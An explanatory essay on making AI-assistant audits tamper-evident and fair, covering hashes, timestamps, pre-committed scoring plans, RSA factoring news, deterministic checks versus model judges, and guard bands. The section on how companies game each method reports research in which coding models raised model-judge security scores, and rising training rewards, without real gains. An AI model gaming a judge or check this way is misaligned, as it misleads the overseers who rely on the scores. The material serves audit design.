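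A signature doesn't show when the auditor made it. The auditor could edit the file in 2030, set the computer's clock back to 2026 and sign again. A trusted timestamp prevents this kind of backdating. The auditor sends the file's hash to an outside company called a timestamp authority, which adds the date and time and signs the combination. The authority never sees the conversations, and nobody can backdate the file without its help.

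A public append-only log is a list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change or remove old ones unnoticed. In a simple version, each entry gets a value that depends on the one before:

$$c_k = \text{SHA-256}(c_{k-1}, \text{entry}_k)$$

Changing entry 500 would change $c_{500}$ and every later value, so anyone who had saved a later value could detect it. Browser makers rely on logs like this to catch false website certificates. Those logs arrange the hashes in a tree, so proving that one entry is among a million takes about 20 hashes. A dishonest operator might still show different lists to different people, so outsiders need to compare the latest values they were shown.

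| Tool | What the auditor does with `verdicts.csv` | What it shows in 2034 | What the auditor could still have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | Sends it to both companies | The file matches the one from 2026 | Edited the file before hashing it |
| Signature | Signs the hash | The holder of the auditor's key vouched for this version | Signed another version later |
| Trusted timestamp | Has an outside authority date the hash | This version existed by that date | Timestamped several versions and shown one |
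| Public log | Publishes the hash under the audit's name | How many versions the auditor registered, and in what order | Left a version unregistered |

### Committing before the judge runs

None of these tools stops an auditor from running a judge ten times and signing only the run that the client prefers. Suppose the judge flags 84 transcripts on average, with a standard deviation of 5, and the contract allows 80. A single run has about a 24% chance of passing. The chance that at least one of ten independent runs passes is

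$$1 - (1 - 0.24)^{10} \approx 94\%$$

The lowest of the ten would typically have about 76 flags. The file would be genuine, because the judge really did return those verdicts.

To rule this out, the auditor can commit to a plan before scoring anything. The plan gives the rubric (the written criteria and full prompt), the judge's version and settings, the seed, the number of runs and the rule for combining them. It should also say what happens if a run crashes, because an auditor could use a crash as an excuse to discard an unwanted result. The auditor publishes the plan's hash, scores the transcripts and then releases the plan, so that anyone can check that it matches the hash. If the plan is short enough to guess, the auditor should add a long random string before hashing it, so that no one can work out its contents by hashing likely versions.

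The commitment has loopholes. An auditor could timestamp ten plans in private and reveal the most convenient one, so the hash has to go to both companies or into a public log. An auditor who already has the transcripts could also try many seeds or rubrics before committing to one. Choosing the seed with public dice rolls, as election audits do, prevents this for seeds if both companies have already recorded the hash of the frozen logs. To protect the rubric too, the auditor should develop it on conversations that won't count in the audit. Before the rolls, the auditor should also publish the hash of a plan for how the rolls will determine the seed.

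The whole audit needs only one set of rolls, because software can hash the rolled number with the run number to get a separate seed for each run.

If an open judge runs deterministically on known hardware, the seed fixes the verdicts, and others can replay them. Cheating is easier with a hosted judge, because the same seed may give different verdicts and the auditor could run the whole plan twice and keep the better result. Five runs over 1,000 transcripts take 5,000 requests, so the auditor would have to explain a bill from the provider for 10,000. The auditor could get around that check by using a second account, so in a bitter dispute the supplier might reasonably ask to watch the runs.

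### A hash for every prompt and response

Tetteh and colleagues use hashes in their hazard-analysis tool because they can't count on repeated requests to produce identical output. The tool reaches its models through OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers. OpenRouter passes on the seed but doesn't guarantee that it will have any effect, and may send a repeated request to different servers. When the tool analysed its own design with three different seeds, Gemini 2.5 Flash listed 128 potentially unsafe actions every time, while Claude Sonnet 4 listed 253 on average, with a standard deviation of about 17.

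The team therefore relies on "a hash trail that proves what was sent and received" for reproducibility. The tool logs each request on its own line, with the two hashes. It also hashes the description of the system under analysis and the written principles that guide the model, so a reviewer can detect an unannounced change to either.

"Proves" is too strong a word for a log that its owner can edit. The team describes no signature, outside timestamp or chain linking one line to the next. Someone with access to the files could therefore rewrite a response, compute its new hash and replace the line. Sending the log's hash to a timestamp authority after each run would fix most of this problem at very little cost.

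By default, the tool stores hashes instead of the text, but this may not even keep a model judge's verdicts secret. If the response is just "Yes" or "No", anyone can hash both words and see which one matches.

An intact audit trail can also contain a misleading result. In an early run, the tool's analysis of itself covered all eight of the team's governance rules, such as keeping an audit log, only when the model had received the full set of principles. When the team repeated the experiment at temperature zero, the analysis covered six of the eight rules with no principles and three with the full set. Every hash from the early run could have been correct. The team discovered the problem by rerunning the experiment, and disclosed it.

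The trail also can't show records that were never added to it. The team's list of hazards includes "an LLM call that is never logged". In the pharmacy's case, the supplier might delete 300 embarrassing conversations before handing over its logs, and every later hash would still match. Numbering conversations as they happen helps, because a jump from 20,411 to 20,413 shows that one is missing. The auditor can also compare the total with a record that the supplier doesn't control, such as the pharmacy's own count of customer chats.

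### How signatures age

Anyone who can factor $n$ into its two primes can calculate the private key and sign whatever they like. McPherrin (2026) did this to E-Certify, a defunct Canadian company that vouched for the identity of websites, in *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*. E-Certify's key from the 1990s had 512 bits, or about 155 digits. A desktop computer factored it in 32 hours, and McPherrin issued a new certificate in E-Certify's name that a 1999 version of the Netscape browser accepted. This endangers nobody, since E-Certify's certificates expired in 2003. But if an auditor had signed a file with a 512-bit key in 1999, the signature alone would no longer prove that the file is genuine, because anyone with a decent computer could forge one in a day or two.

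On 19 September 2026, Stephen Weis used Claude to factor RSA-896, a challenge number of 896 bits. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that this was the second factoring record in 16 days, and that ordinary computers still cannot factor 2,048-bit keys. Few audit findings are as easy to check as this result. Weis (2026) published the two primes, which have 135 digits each, in *RSA-896*, and anyone can multiply them to confirm the result in a fraction of a second without rerunning Claude.

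Attackers can also forge some signatures without recovering the key. *New Attack Against RSA* (Schneier, 2026) describes researchers who did this for a 1,024-bit key without factoring it. The work took 1,380 core-years over five months, equivalent to about 3,300 processor cores running continuously. The attack works only on signatures without padding, and most real systems add padding. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the agents made attacks on 1,024-bit keys even cheaper in November.

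Some weaknesses in cryptography may stay secret for a while. On 2 December 2026, three US agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, though the agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat". *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of classified and military networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. The NSA's guidance suggests 3,072-bit RSA as a stopgap for systems that can't switch yet. The agencies didn't name the affected algorithms, and the names were still not public on 4 December (Soghoian, 2026, *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*). A British official confirmed that the discovery was new and valid but also declined to give details (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption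 threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

An auditor who signs a file this month therefore can't be sure which schemes the discovery affects. Signing with two unrelated schemes is a sensible precaution, because a forger would have to break both. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) recommends "cryptographic agility", which broadly means being able to replace an algorithm without rebuilding the system around it (*Cryptographic agility*).

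### Renewing a timestamp before it fails

An old signature remains good evidence if someone can show that it existed before forgery became possible. IETF's *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an internet standard from 2007 also known as RFC 4998, sets out a format for showing this. Before a timestamp's algorithm becomes unsafe, the archive gets a new timestamp that covers both the data and the old timestamps. For the pharmacy's audit, the record might develop like this:

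| Year | What happens | Signature scheme |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | A timestamp covers `verdicts.csv` | 3,072-bit RSA |
| 2030 | A second timestamp covers `verdicts.csv` and the first timestamp | Post-quantum |
| 2034 | The second auditor checks both timestamps | |

In 2034 the post-quantum timestamp shows that the RSA timestamp already existed in 2030. If nobody could forge 3,072-bit RSA signatures in 2030, the 2026 date is genuine, even if forging them has since become easy. But if RSA had failed in 2031 and the archive had waited until 2032, the new timestamp would show only that the RSA timestamp, possibly forged, existed in 2032. Because the first people to break a scheme may not announce it, the archive should renew its timestamps well before the last safe moment. As a rough guide, a US executive order of June 2026 requires the most important government systems to adopt post-quantum signatures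 by 2031.

Hash functions can weaken too. When one does, a forged file might match the old hash, so the archive has to hash the original files again with a stronger function, which it can't do if it kept only the hashes. The work is still modest because one timestamp can cover many files.

Advances in factoring don't affect SHA-256, and a quantum computer would weaken it far less than RSA. If both companies have had the file's 64-character hash on paper since 2026, they can confirm without a signature that the file is unchanged.

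### Certificates under Rules 902(13) and 902(14)

In US federal courts, a written certificate from a qualified person can replace a witness's testimony that a record is authentic, under Rules 902(13) and 902(14) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, in force since December 2017. The party offering the record must give the other side reasonable written notice and a chance to inspect the record and the certificate.

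Rule 902(13) covers records that an electronic process or system generates, if the certificate shows that the system "produces an accurate result". For a model judge, the certificate should be narrow, because a technician can certify that the logging software accurately recorded the judge's output but can't certify in the same way that the judge was right about "take two of the white ones".

Rule 902(14) covers data copied from a device, storage medium or file, if "a process of digital identification" authenticates the copy. According to the rule's official note, this usually means comparing hashes. In 2034, a technician could certify that the copy of `verdicts.csv` offered in court has the same hash as the file on the auditor's drive. But the hashes would also match if someone had edited the file on the drive in 2030. To rule that out, the pharmacy needs the timestamp from 2026.

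## Whether audits should prefer deterministic checks

An audit can cost a supplier its contract, so the supplier needs a way to contest the result. The main argument for preferring deterministic checks starts from that need:

1. An audit finding must be open to challenge.
2. To challenge a finding, someone must be able to repeat the check and get the same result.
3. Only a deterministic check guarantees the same result.

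If all three statements are true, an auditor should use fixed code wherever possible and a model judge only as a last resort. The main argument against this is that an audit exists to find faults, and fixed code can miss the same faults every time.

### Whether a challenge needs the same result

A finding that can end a contract must be open to challenge. This matters less if nobody outside the company relies on the finding. For example, a developer who scans an assistant's logs for mistakes every night can just read whatever the scan flags.

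The claim that answering a challenge requires repeating the check is weaker. If the pharmacy's supplier accuses the auditor of inventing the total, repeating the check would settle the matter. But the supplier is more likely to object that a particular conversation was harmless, or that the method over-reports violations. Reading the conversation can settle the first objection, and comparing the method's verdicts with human labels can settle the second, so neither requires a second run. Financial auditors already answer challenges with working papers, and DNA laboratories answer them with error rates from known samples, even though a second examiner may get a different number.

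Repeating a check is still valuable because it is cheap and takes little expertise. A small supplier can rerun a keyword search in a second, but it would have to pay pharmacists to read the transcripts.

An auditor can guarantee identical verdicts from a model judge, as with deterministic checks, by running an open model with batch-invariant kernels on fixed hardware. This setup is somewhat slower and rules out hosted models, which may be more accurate.

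*Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) offers a partial solution for hosted models. A program gets an answer from one model at temperature zero, then one or two more using a different prompt or a model from another family. A fixed function compares the answers and returns one of five outcomes, and the program acts without human review only when the outcome is "agree". Chejarla could not reproduce the models' answers on the hosted service, but anyone can replay the decision from the recorded answers.

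The replayed decision can still be wrong. In a test on 6,000 questions, the strictest version of this method acted on 70% of the items and 16% of the errors. If a model got 200 of 1,000 questions wrong, about 32 wrong answers would pass at that rate, and each would pass again on every replay.

When fixed code and a model judge are about equally accurate, an auditor should choose the code because others can check it more easily. That advantage does not justify using a much less accurate check.

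### An audit of investment advice without a model judge

The case for deterministic checks is strongest when code can test the requirement directly. In *Auditing AI Investment Recommendations as Executable Actions*, Barbieri, Vargas and Ferraz (2026) used code to check whether a customer could carry out an AI system's investment advice, given the available cash, the permitted investments and the broker's fees. They didn't try to predict whether the advice would make money.

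The broker in their example charges \$2.50 for each \$1,000 of an order, or part of it. The fee for an order of $a$ dollars is

$$f(a) = \left\lceil \frac{a}{1000} \right\rceil \times 2.50$$

where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. A customer with \$900 pays \$2.50 for one order, but \$5.00 for two orders of \$450. The code rejects the split because it adds to the fee. It also rejects orders below \$250, where the fee would exceed 1% of the investment, and advice that cites a fact missing from the stored scenario. Each rejection names the rule that the advice broke, and anyone with the stored inputs can replay it.

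Barbieri and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 24 deliberately difficult scenarios, with three runs for each prompt. The table gives the share of runs in which the advice broke no rule:

| What the prompt included | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The scenario only | 60% | 53% |
| The rules in words | 58% | 57% |
| Fee arithmetic already worked out | 100% | 99% |

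When the models were given only the scenario, GPT-5.5's invalid advice always came from arithmetic mistakes, while Claude Opus 4.8 usually failed because it gave no amounts. Supplying the arithmetic fixed nearly all of these failures, so Barbieri and colleagues conclude that the models mainly lacked calculation, not judgement. An auditor would have little reason to use another language model to check this arithmetic.

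The other experiment shows why determinism isn't enough. It used an artificial advisor that usually picked the same investments as a reference policy but split its orders badly. Its agreement with the reference was 0.94, slightly above the 0.92 of an advisor that followed every rule, but only 58% of its recommendations were valid. Fixed code computed both measures, and both can be reproduced exactly. An auditor who reported only agreement would have ranked the worse advisor first.

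Barbieri and colleagues also argue that Goodhart's law, a common objection to fixed rules, doesn't apply when the measure is the requirement. The law holds that a measure becomes less useful once people start optimizing for it, but an advisor that learns never to overspend has learned exactly what the rule requires. This argument is persuasive for cash limits and fees. It doesn't help the pharmacy's keyword check, because an assistant can learn to avoid writing "mg" and still give dosing advice.

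### Missing the same violations every time

The keyword check in the pharmacy example misses 40 of the 100 violations on every run. If the pharmacy repeated the audit every year with the same keywords, it could keep missing replies such as "take two of the white ones". The model judge misses about 10, and a second run may catch some of those. For a patient who might take the wrong dose, catching more violations matters more than getting the same total on every run.

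Adding more patterns may not solve the problem. Jo repaired the pattern-based scorer with six general rules, based on an earlier set of 32 cases, before testing it on the car-wash question. Its error rate on the new cases was still far above the 15% limit Jo had set in advance for rejecting it.

Model judges also make it practical to examine much more material. Salunkhe and colleagues used one to audit AI agents because each attempt to reproduce a paper involved dozens to hundreds of steps, plus logs and saved files. The judge could review an attempt in minutes. Their human graders read every attempt once, but a team of people would struggle to do that after every new version of an agent.

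Model judges may also be inaccurate on tasks that fixed code handles badly. The research organisation RAND reports that traditional automatic measures fail on open-ended tasks with a written scoring guide, but also that existing model judges are biased and often disagree with experts, particularly in specialized scientific or safety-critical fields. Pharmacy advice is both specialized and safety-critical, so an auditor can't assume that the judge catches 90% of violations without testing it.

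### Fairness near a threshold

Finding more violations doesn't fully answer the supplier's complaint about varying results. Suppose the contract set its limit on the flagged rate instead of the true violation rate, and the assistant failed if the judge flagged more than 12% of conversations. The judge flags 11.7% on average, with a standard deviation of 0.6 percentage points between runs. If the totals roughly follow a normal curve, the chance that a single run fails the assistant is

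$$P\left(Z > \frac{12 - 11.7}{0.6}\right) = P(Z > 0.5) \approx 0.31$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. The same assistant, with the same 1,000 transcripts, would fail in about 3 runs out of 10. A supplier that lost its contract this way could fairly complain that a competitor with an identical record might have passed.

Averaging nine runs reduces the standard deviation to 0.2 points and the chance of failing to about 7%. Reducing that chance to 1% would take 22 runs. These figures assume that the runs are independent, but they may not be. For example, a provider's update could make the judge slightly stricter on the day of the audit, which would raise all nine totals together. With a correlation of 0.25 between runs, the assistant would still fail about 19% of the time on the average of nine.

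The keyword check would pass this assistant every time, because it always reports 6.9%. But a 12% limit is much more lenient for the keyword check than for the judge. With the example's error rates, the judge's average reaches 12% when the true violation rate is about 10.3%, while the keyword check doesn't reach it until the true rate is about 18.6%. A contract could instead set a limit of 7.1% for the keyword check. That also corresponds to a true rate of 10.3%, but only while the check still catches 60% of violations. Any limit on a flagged rate should therefore name the check and its version.

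Fixed code also treats suppliers equally only when it scores the same transcripts. Suppose a deterministic check would flag 11.7% of all an assistant's conversations. In random samples of 1,000, the flagged share would exceed 12% about 38% of the time because of sampling error. Replacing the judge with code would make a dispute over one set of files easier to settle, but a borderline assistant could still fail because of which conversations were sampled.

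Testing laboratories have long had to make similar decisions. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the international laboratory accreditation association ILAC, describes the guard band, a safety margin between the legal limit and the value at which a laboratory passes or fails something. Without a guard band, a pass or fail based on a result exactly at the limit has about a 50% chance of being wrong. Anti-doping laboratories add a guard band of 1.645 standard uncertainties to the limit, so an athlete whose true level is exactly at the limit has about a 5% chance of failing.

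The same margin for the pharmacy's judge would be about 1 point. If an assistant failed only above 13%, one averaging 11.7% would fail in fewer than 2% of runs on the same transcripts. The margin would have to be about 1.7 points to allow for sampling error as well.

ILAC also describes a rule with four results: pass, conditional pass, conditional fail and fail. The two conditional results mean that the measurement is too close to the limit to be sure whether the true value is within it. The choice of guard band can change the result, so the laboratory and its customer should agree on the rule before measuring. The pharmacy and its supplier could write such a rule into their contract.

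### How companies can game each method

A company that knows how an auditor will score its system can try to improve the score without improving the system. With a fixed check, this can happen without dishonesty, because a developer who keeps revising the assistant until it passes might change only the wording of its advice.

Text can also sway a model judge in ways that it can't sway code. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls test suites and other deterministic checks the "gold standard" because a model can't persuade them. It warns that a model revising its work against a judge may learn to imitate surface features of good work. However, a system can still satisfy a weak test without any persuasion, as the fluid simulation program with no grid did.

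In *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*, Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured how far different security checks could mislead a coding model. The model revised its programs over five rounds using feedback from one check, while the researchers used hidden tests to measure whether the programs were secure and worked. When the check was a model judge that read the source code, the share of programs it rated secure rose by 16 points, but the hidden test results didn't improve. With CodeQL, a fixed code analyser, the share rated secure rose by only 5 points, but the hidden test results improved by 6.7 points.

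That comparison favours fixed code, but Le and colleagues' training experiment was less favourable. They trained two small models with rewards for secure code from either a fixed analyser or a model trained to score security. For the smaller model, both rewards kept rising while the hidden results eventually fell. Averaging the two rewards did not fix this.

Keeping part of the audit secret makes it harder to game. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the governments in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping test questions or answers private so that models are less likely to have trained on them. But a supplier can't challenge a keyword list it isn't allowed to see.

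An auditor could get most of both benefits by committing to the list or the judge's prompt in advance and revealing it after scoring. The next audit would need a new list, and the auditor could use the new list to score some of the old transcripts and see how much of any change in the rate came from the change of list.

### Code for counting and a judge for meaning

Many of the recommendations combine the two methods. Shergadwala recommends dividing the work between them by rule. This loses little, because code is better at counting and the judges' verdicts on tone were very stable. Shergadwala also advises developers to replace natural-language instructions with structured formats where possible, so that code can check more of the rules.

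*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* similarly recommends a deterministic check "wherever a deterministic check exists" and a judge only for criteria that code can't verify. It adds that a model should never judge its own output. The first recommendation is too broad for audits, because the deterministic check for dosing advice misses 40% of violations. A better rule would be to use code wherever it checks the requirement directly or has proved at least as accurate as the judge.

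The International Network says in its guide that automation, which it takes to include model judges, can push evaluators towards things that machines score easily and away from what they wanted to measure. It therefore advises evaluators to decide explicitly whether to automate, and to compare automated scores with human judgements on a representative sample.

Other teams use both methods but rely on one of them for the final result. Tetteh and colleagues use fixed text patterns as the main measure in their hazard-analysis tool and a model judge only as a cross-check, partly because using the judge makes every measurement depend on an outside service. The two methods agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.39, so at least one of them is often wrong, but the kappa doesn't show which. Salunkhe and colleagues use the judge to find violations and record each one's type and severity, then use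 code to adjust the score and derive the verdict. Anyone can repeat the scoring from the recorded violations, although running the judge again might produce different ones.

### A judge only for the uncertain cases

Le and colleagues divide the work by case instead of by rule. Their system, FALCON, looks for security flaws in a program by observing how it behaves under attack. A language model writes small scripts that send the program hostile inputs, without stating the correct outcome. FALCON discards scripts that fake a flaw, for example by performing the forbidden operation themselves, then records what the program does during each remaining attack.

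Fixed code checks each record first. It marks the program as insecure if the program crashed in a dangerous way or if one of 21 detectors finds a known type of flaw. It clears records with no suspicious behaviour, marks anything else "uncertain" and sends it to a model judge. The judge can't overturn the code's verdicts.

| Method | Flaws missed | False alarms | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash detection only | 31.7% | 2.2% | 83.1% |
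| All the fixed code | 2.6% | 2.3% | 97.5% |
| Fixed code, with GPT-5 mini for uncertain cases | 0.2% | 2.7% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 mini for every record | 23.5% | 19.9% | 78.3% |
| GPT-5 mini reading the source code | 29.9% | 51.0% | 60.0% |

The combined design was the most accurate and cost about a seventh as much as having the same judge examine every record. Stronger judges did better than GPT-5 mini on the records, but none exceeded 88% accuracy on its own.

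Whether the judge reduces the total number of errors depends on how common flaws are. In this test, where roughly half of the cases contained a flaw, adding the judge prevented nearly all the misses but slightly increased the false alarms. At the same error rates, it would add more false alarms than it prevented misses if fewer than about 14% of cases contained a flaw. An auditor might still want the judge, because a missed flaw usually does more harm than a false alarm.

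For the pharmacy, code could flag "take 50 mg tonight", clear conversations that never mention medicine and send the rest to the judge. The fixed code would probably be much less accurate than FALCON's, because it would have to interpret ordinary language instead of recorded program behaviour. The auditor should check the code's verdicts against human labels before relying on them, since the judge would never see the conversations the code had flagged or cleared.

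### People for the close cases

An auditor can also use the judge's inconsistent verdicts to decide which transcripts people should read. Suppose the pharmacy's judge scores every transcript five times, and pharmacists read those on which the five verdicts differ. If every verdict were an independent draw, the pharmacists would find nearly all the errors by reading about 170 of the 1,000 transcripts, which would take less than six hours at two minutes each.

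But if the judge makes the same 10 misses and 27 false alarms on every run, no transcript gets mixed verdicts, and the pharmacists correct nothing. Real judges repeat some errors and not others, so the pharmacists should also read a random sample of the transcripts on which all five verdicts agree. A second opinion from a different model can also help. Chejarla found that asking the same model again at a higher temperature was the weakest form of check, and that adding answers from another model family made errors easier to detect.

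Code can also require people to explain their decisions. The tool from Tetteh and colleagues blocks a report from being sent while its fixed checks find errors, but an engineer can override the block by writing a justification, which the tool stores. An auditor who overrules a keyword check or a model judge could also record a justification, so that the supplier can challenge the auditor's reasoning as well as the original verdict.

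### What the EU Code of Practice asks for

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires accuracy and reproducibility but not identical results. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* covers developers of the most advanced models, a group its drafters assumed would be about 5 to 15 companies. The chapter applies to their evaluations of models, not to systems such as the pharmacy's assistant.

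Evaluations for a full risk assessment must meet three conditions, and the Code's glossary defines each:

| Condition | Meaning | Examples of how a developer can show it |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity | Results are "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting | Large enough samples, repeated runs under different conditions, inspection of outputs |
| External validity | Results can stand in for the model's behaviour outside the test | A record of how the test differs from real use |
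| Reproducibility | The same data, code and conditions give "consistent" results | Reproduction by independent third parties, or giving the data and code to the EU's AI Office |

"Consistent" is a weaker requirement than "identical". The Code also lists the use of public APIs as a way to show reproducibility, even though hosted models often return different text for the same prompt. A model judge with a small, measured variation between runs could therefore probably meet the reproducibility condition. A keyword check that missed 40% of violations would be reproducible, but a developer who knew of a better method could hardly claim that its results were as accurate as possible.

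Developers must keep a detailed description of their evaluations and results for at least ten years after a model goes on the market. They can use simpler evaluations, such as automated tests, for routine checks between full assessments, and these don't have to meet the three conditions.

The Code is voluntary. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers may show in other ways that they comply with the EU AI Act, and the Commission's enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed the same three conditions for EU evaluations, plus a fourth they called portability.

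The Code leaves much of the method to the evaluator, and there is little settled practice yet. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on draft guidance until March 2026 and noted that consistent practices for validity and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

### Choosing a method for the purpose

When the aim is to find violations so that a developer can fix them, an auditor should favour sensitivity and use both methods. In the pharmacy example, the keyword check misses 40 of the 100 violations and the judge misses 10. If those misses were unrelated, the two methods together would miss only about 4 violations. If the judge's 10 misses were all among the keyword check's 40, they would miss 10. Together they would also raise about 36 false alarms, but a pharmacist can dismiss those by reading them, and nobody loses a contract because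 of them. An unstable verdict does little harm here and may draw attention to an ambiguous rule.

Fixed code is well suited to monitoring a system for changes over months or years, because it can score every conversation with little compute and any change in the results must come from the conversations. But an update to the assistant can change the share of real cases the code catches, so the auditor should have people or a validated judge score a random sample of conversations after each update.

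FALCON also uses different methods for different purposes. When it helps a model repair its code, it uses the model judge for uncertain cases, because an unresolved verdict would waste a round of repairs. When it is used to train a model, it relies only on deterministic checks and treats uncertain cases as safe, because repeated false alarms would penalize correct programs and push the model towards overcautious code.

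Certification tells outsiders that a system meets a standard, so every applicant should face the same test. Code is the best way to check exact requirements. For rules about meaning, the certifier can use one judge with a frozen version and prompt for all applicants, and validate it on each applicant's system. If the provider withdraws the judge, the certifier can rescore earlier applicants' stored transcripts with its replacement. Because a wrongly certified system could harm the public, the guard band should make passing harder. If the limit on the flagged rate is 12% and the guard band is 1 point, an assistant would need a flagged rate below 11% to pass.

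Enforcement, such as a fine or the end of a contract, calls for a guard band in the other direction, because a mistake would harm the accused company. Police similarly need to be confident that a driver was speeding before they issue a ticket. The auditor can use code or a judge to find possible violations, but a person should confirm the violation in every conversation that the penalty depends on. A pharmacist could read the 117 conversations the judge flagged in about four hours. The supplier could then dispute specific conversations, and it would matter much less if another run gave a different total.
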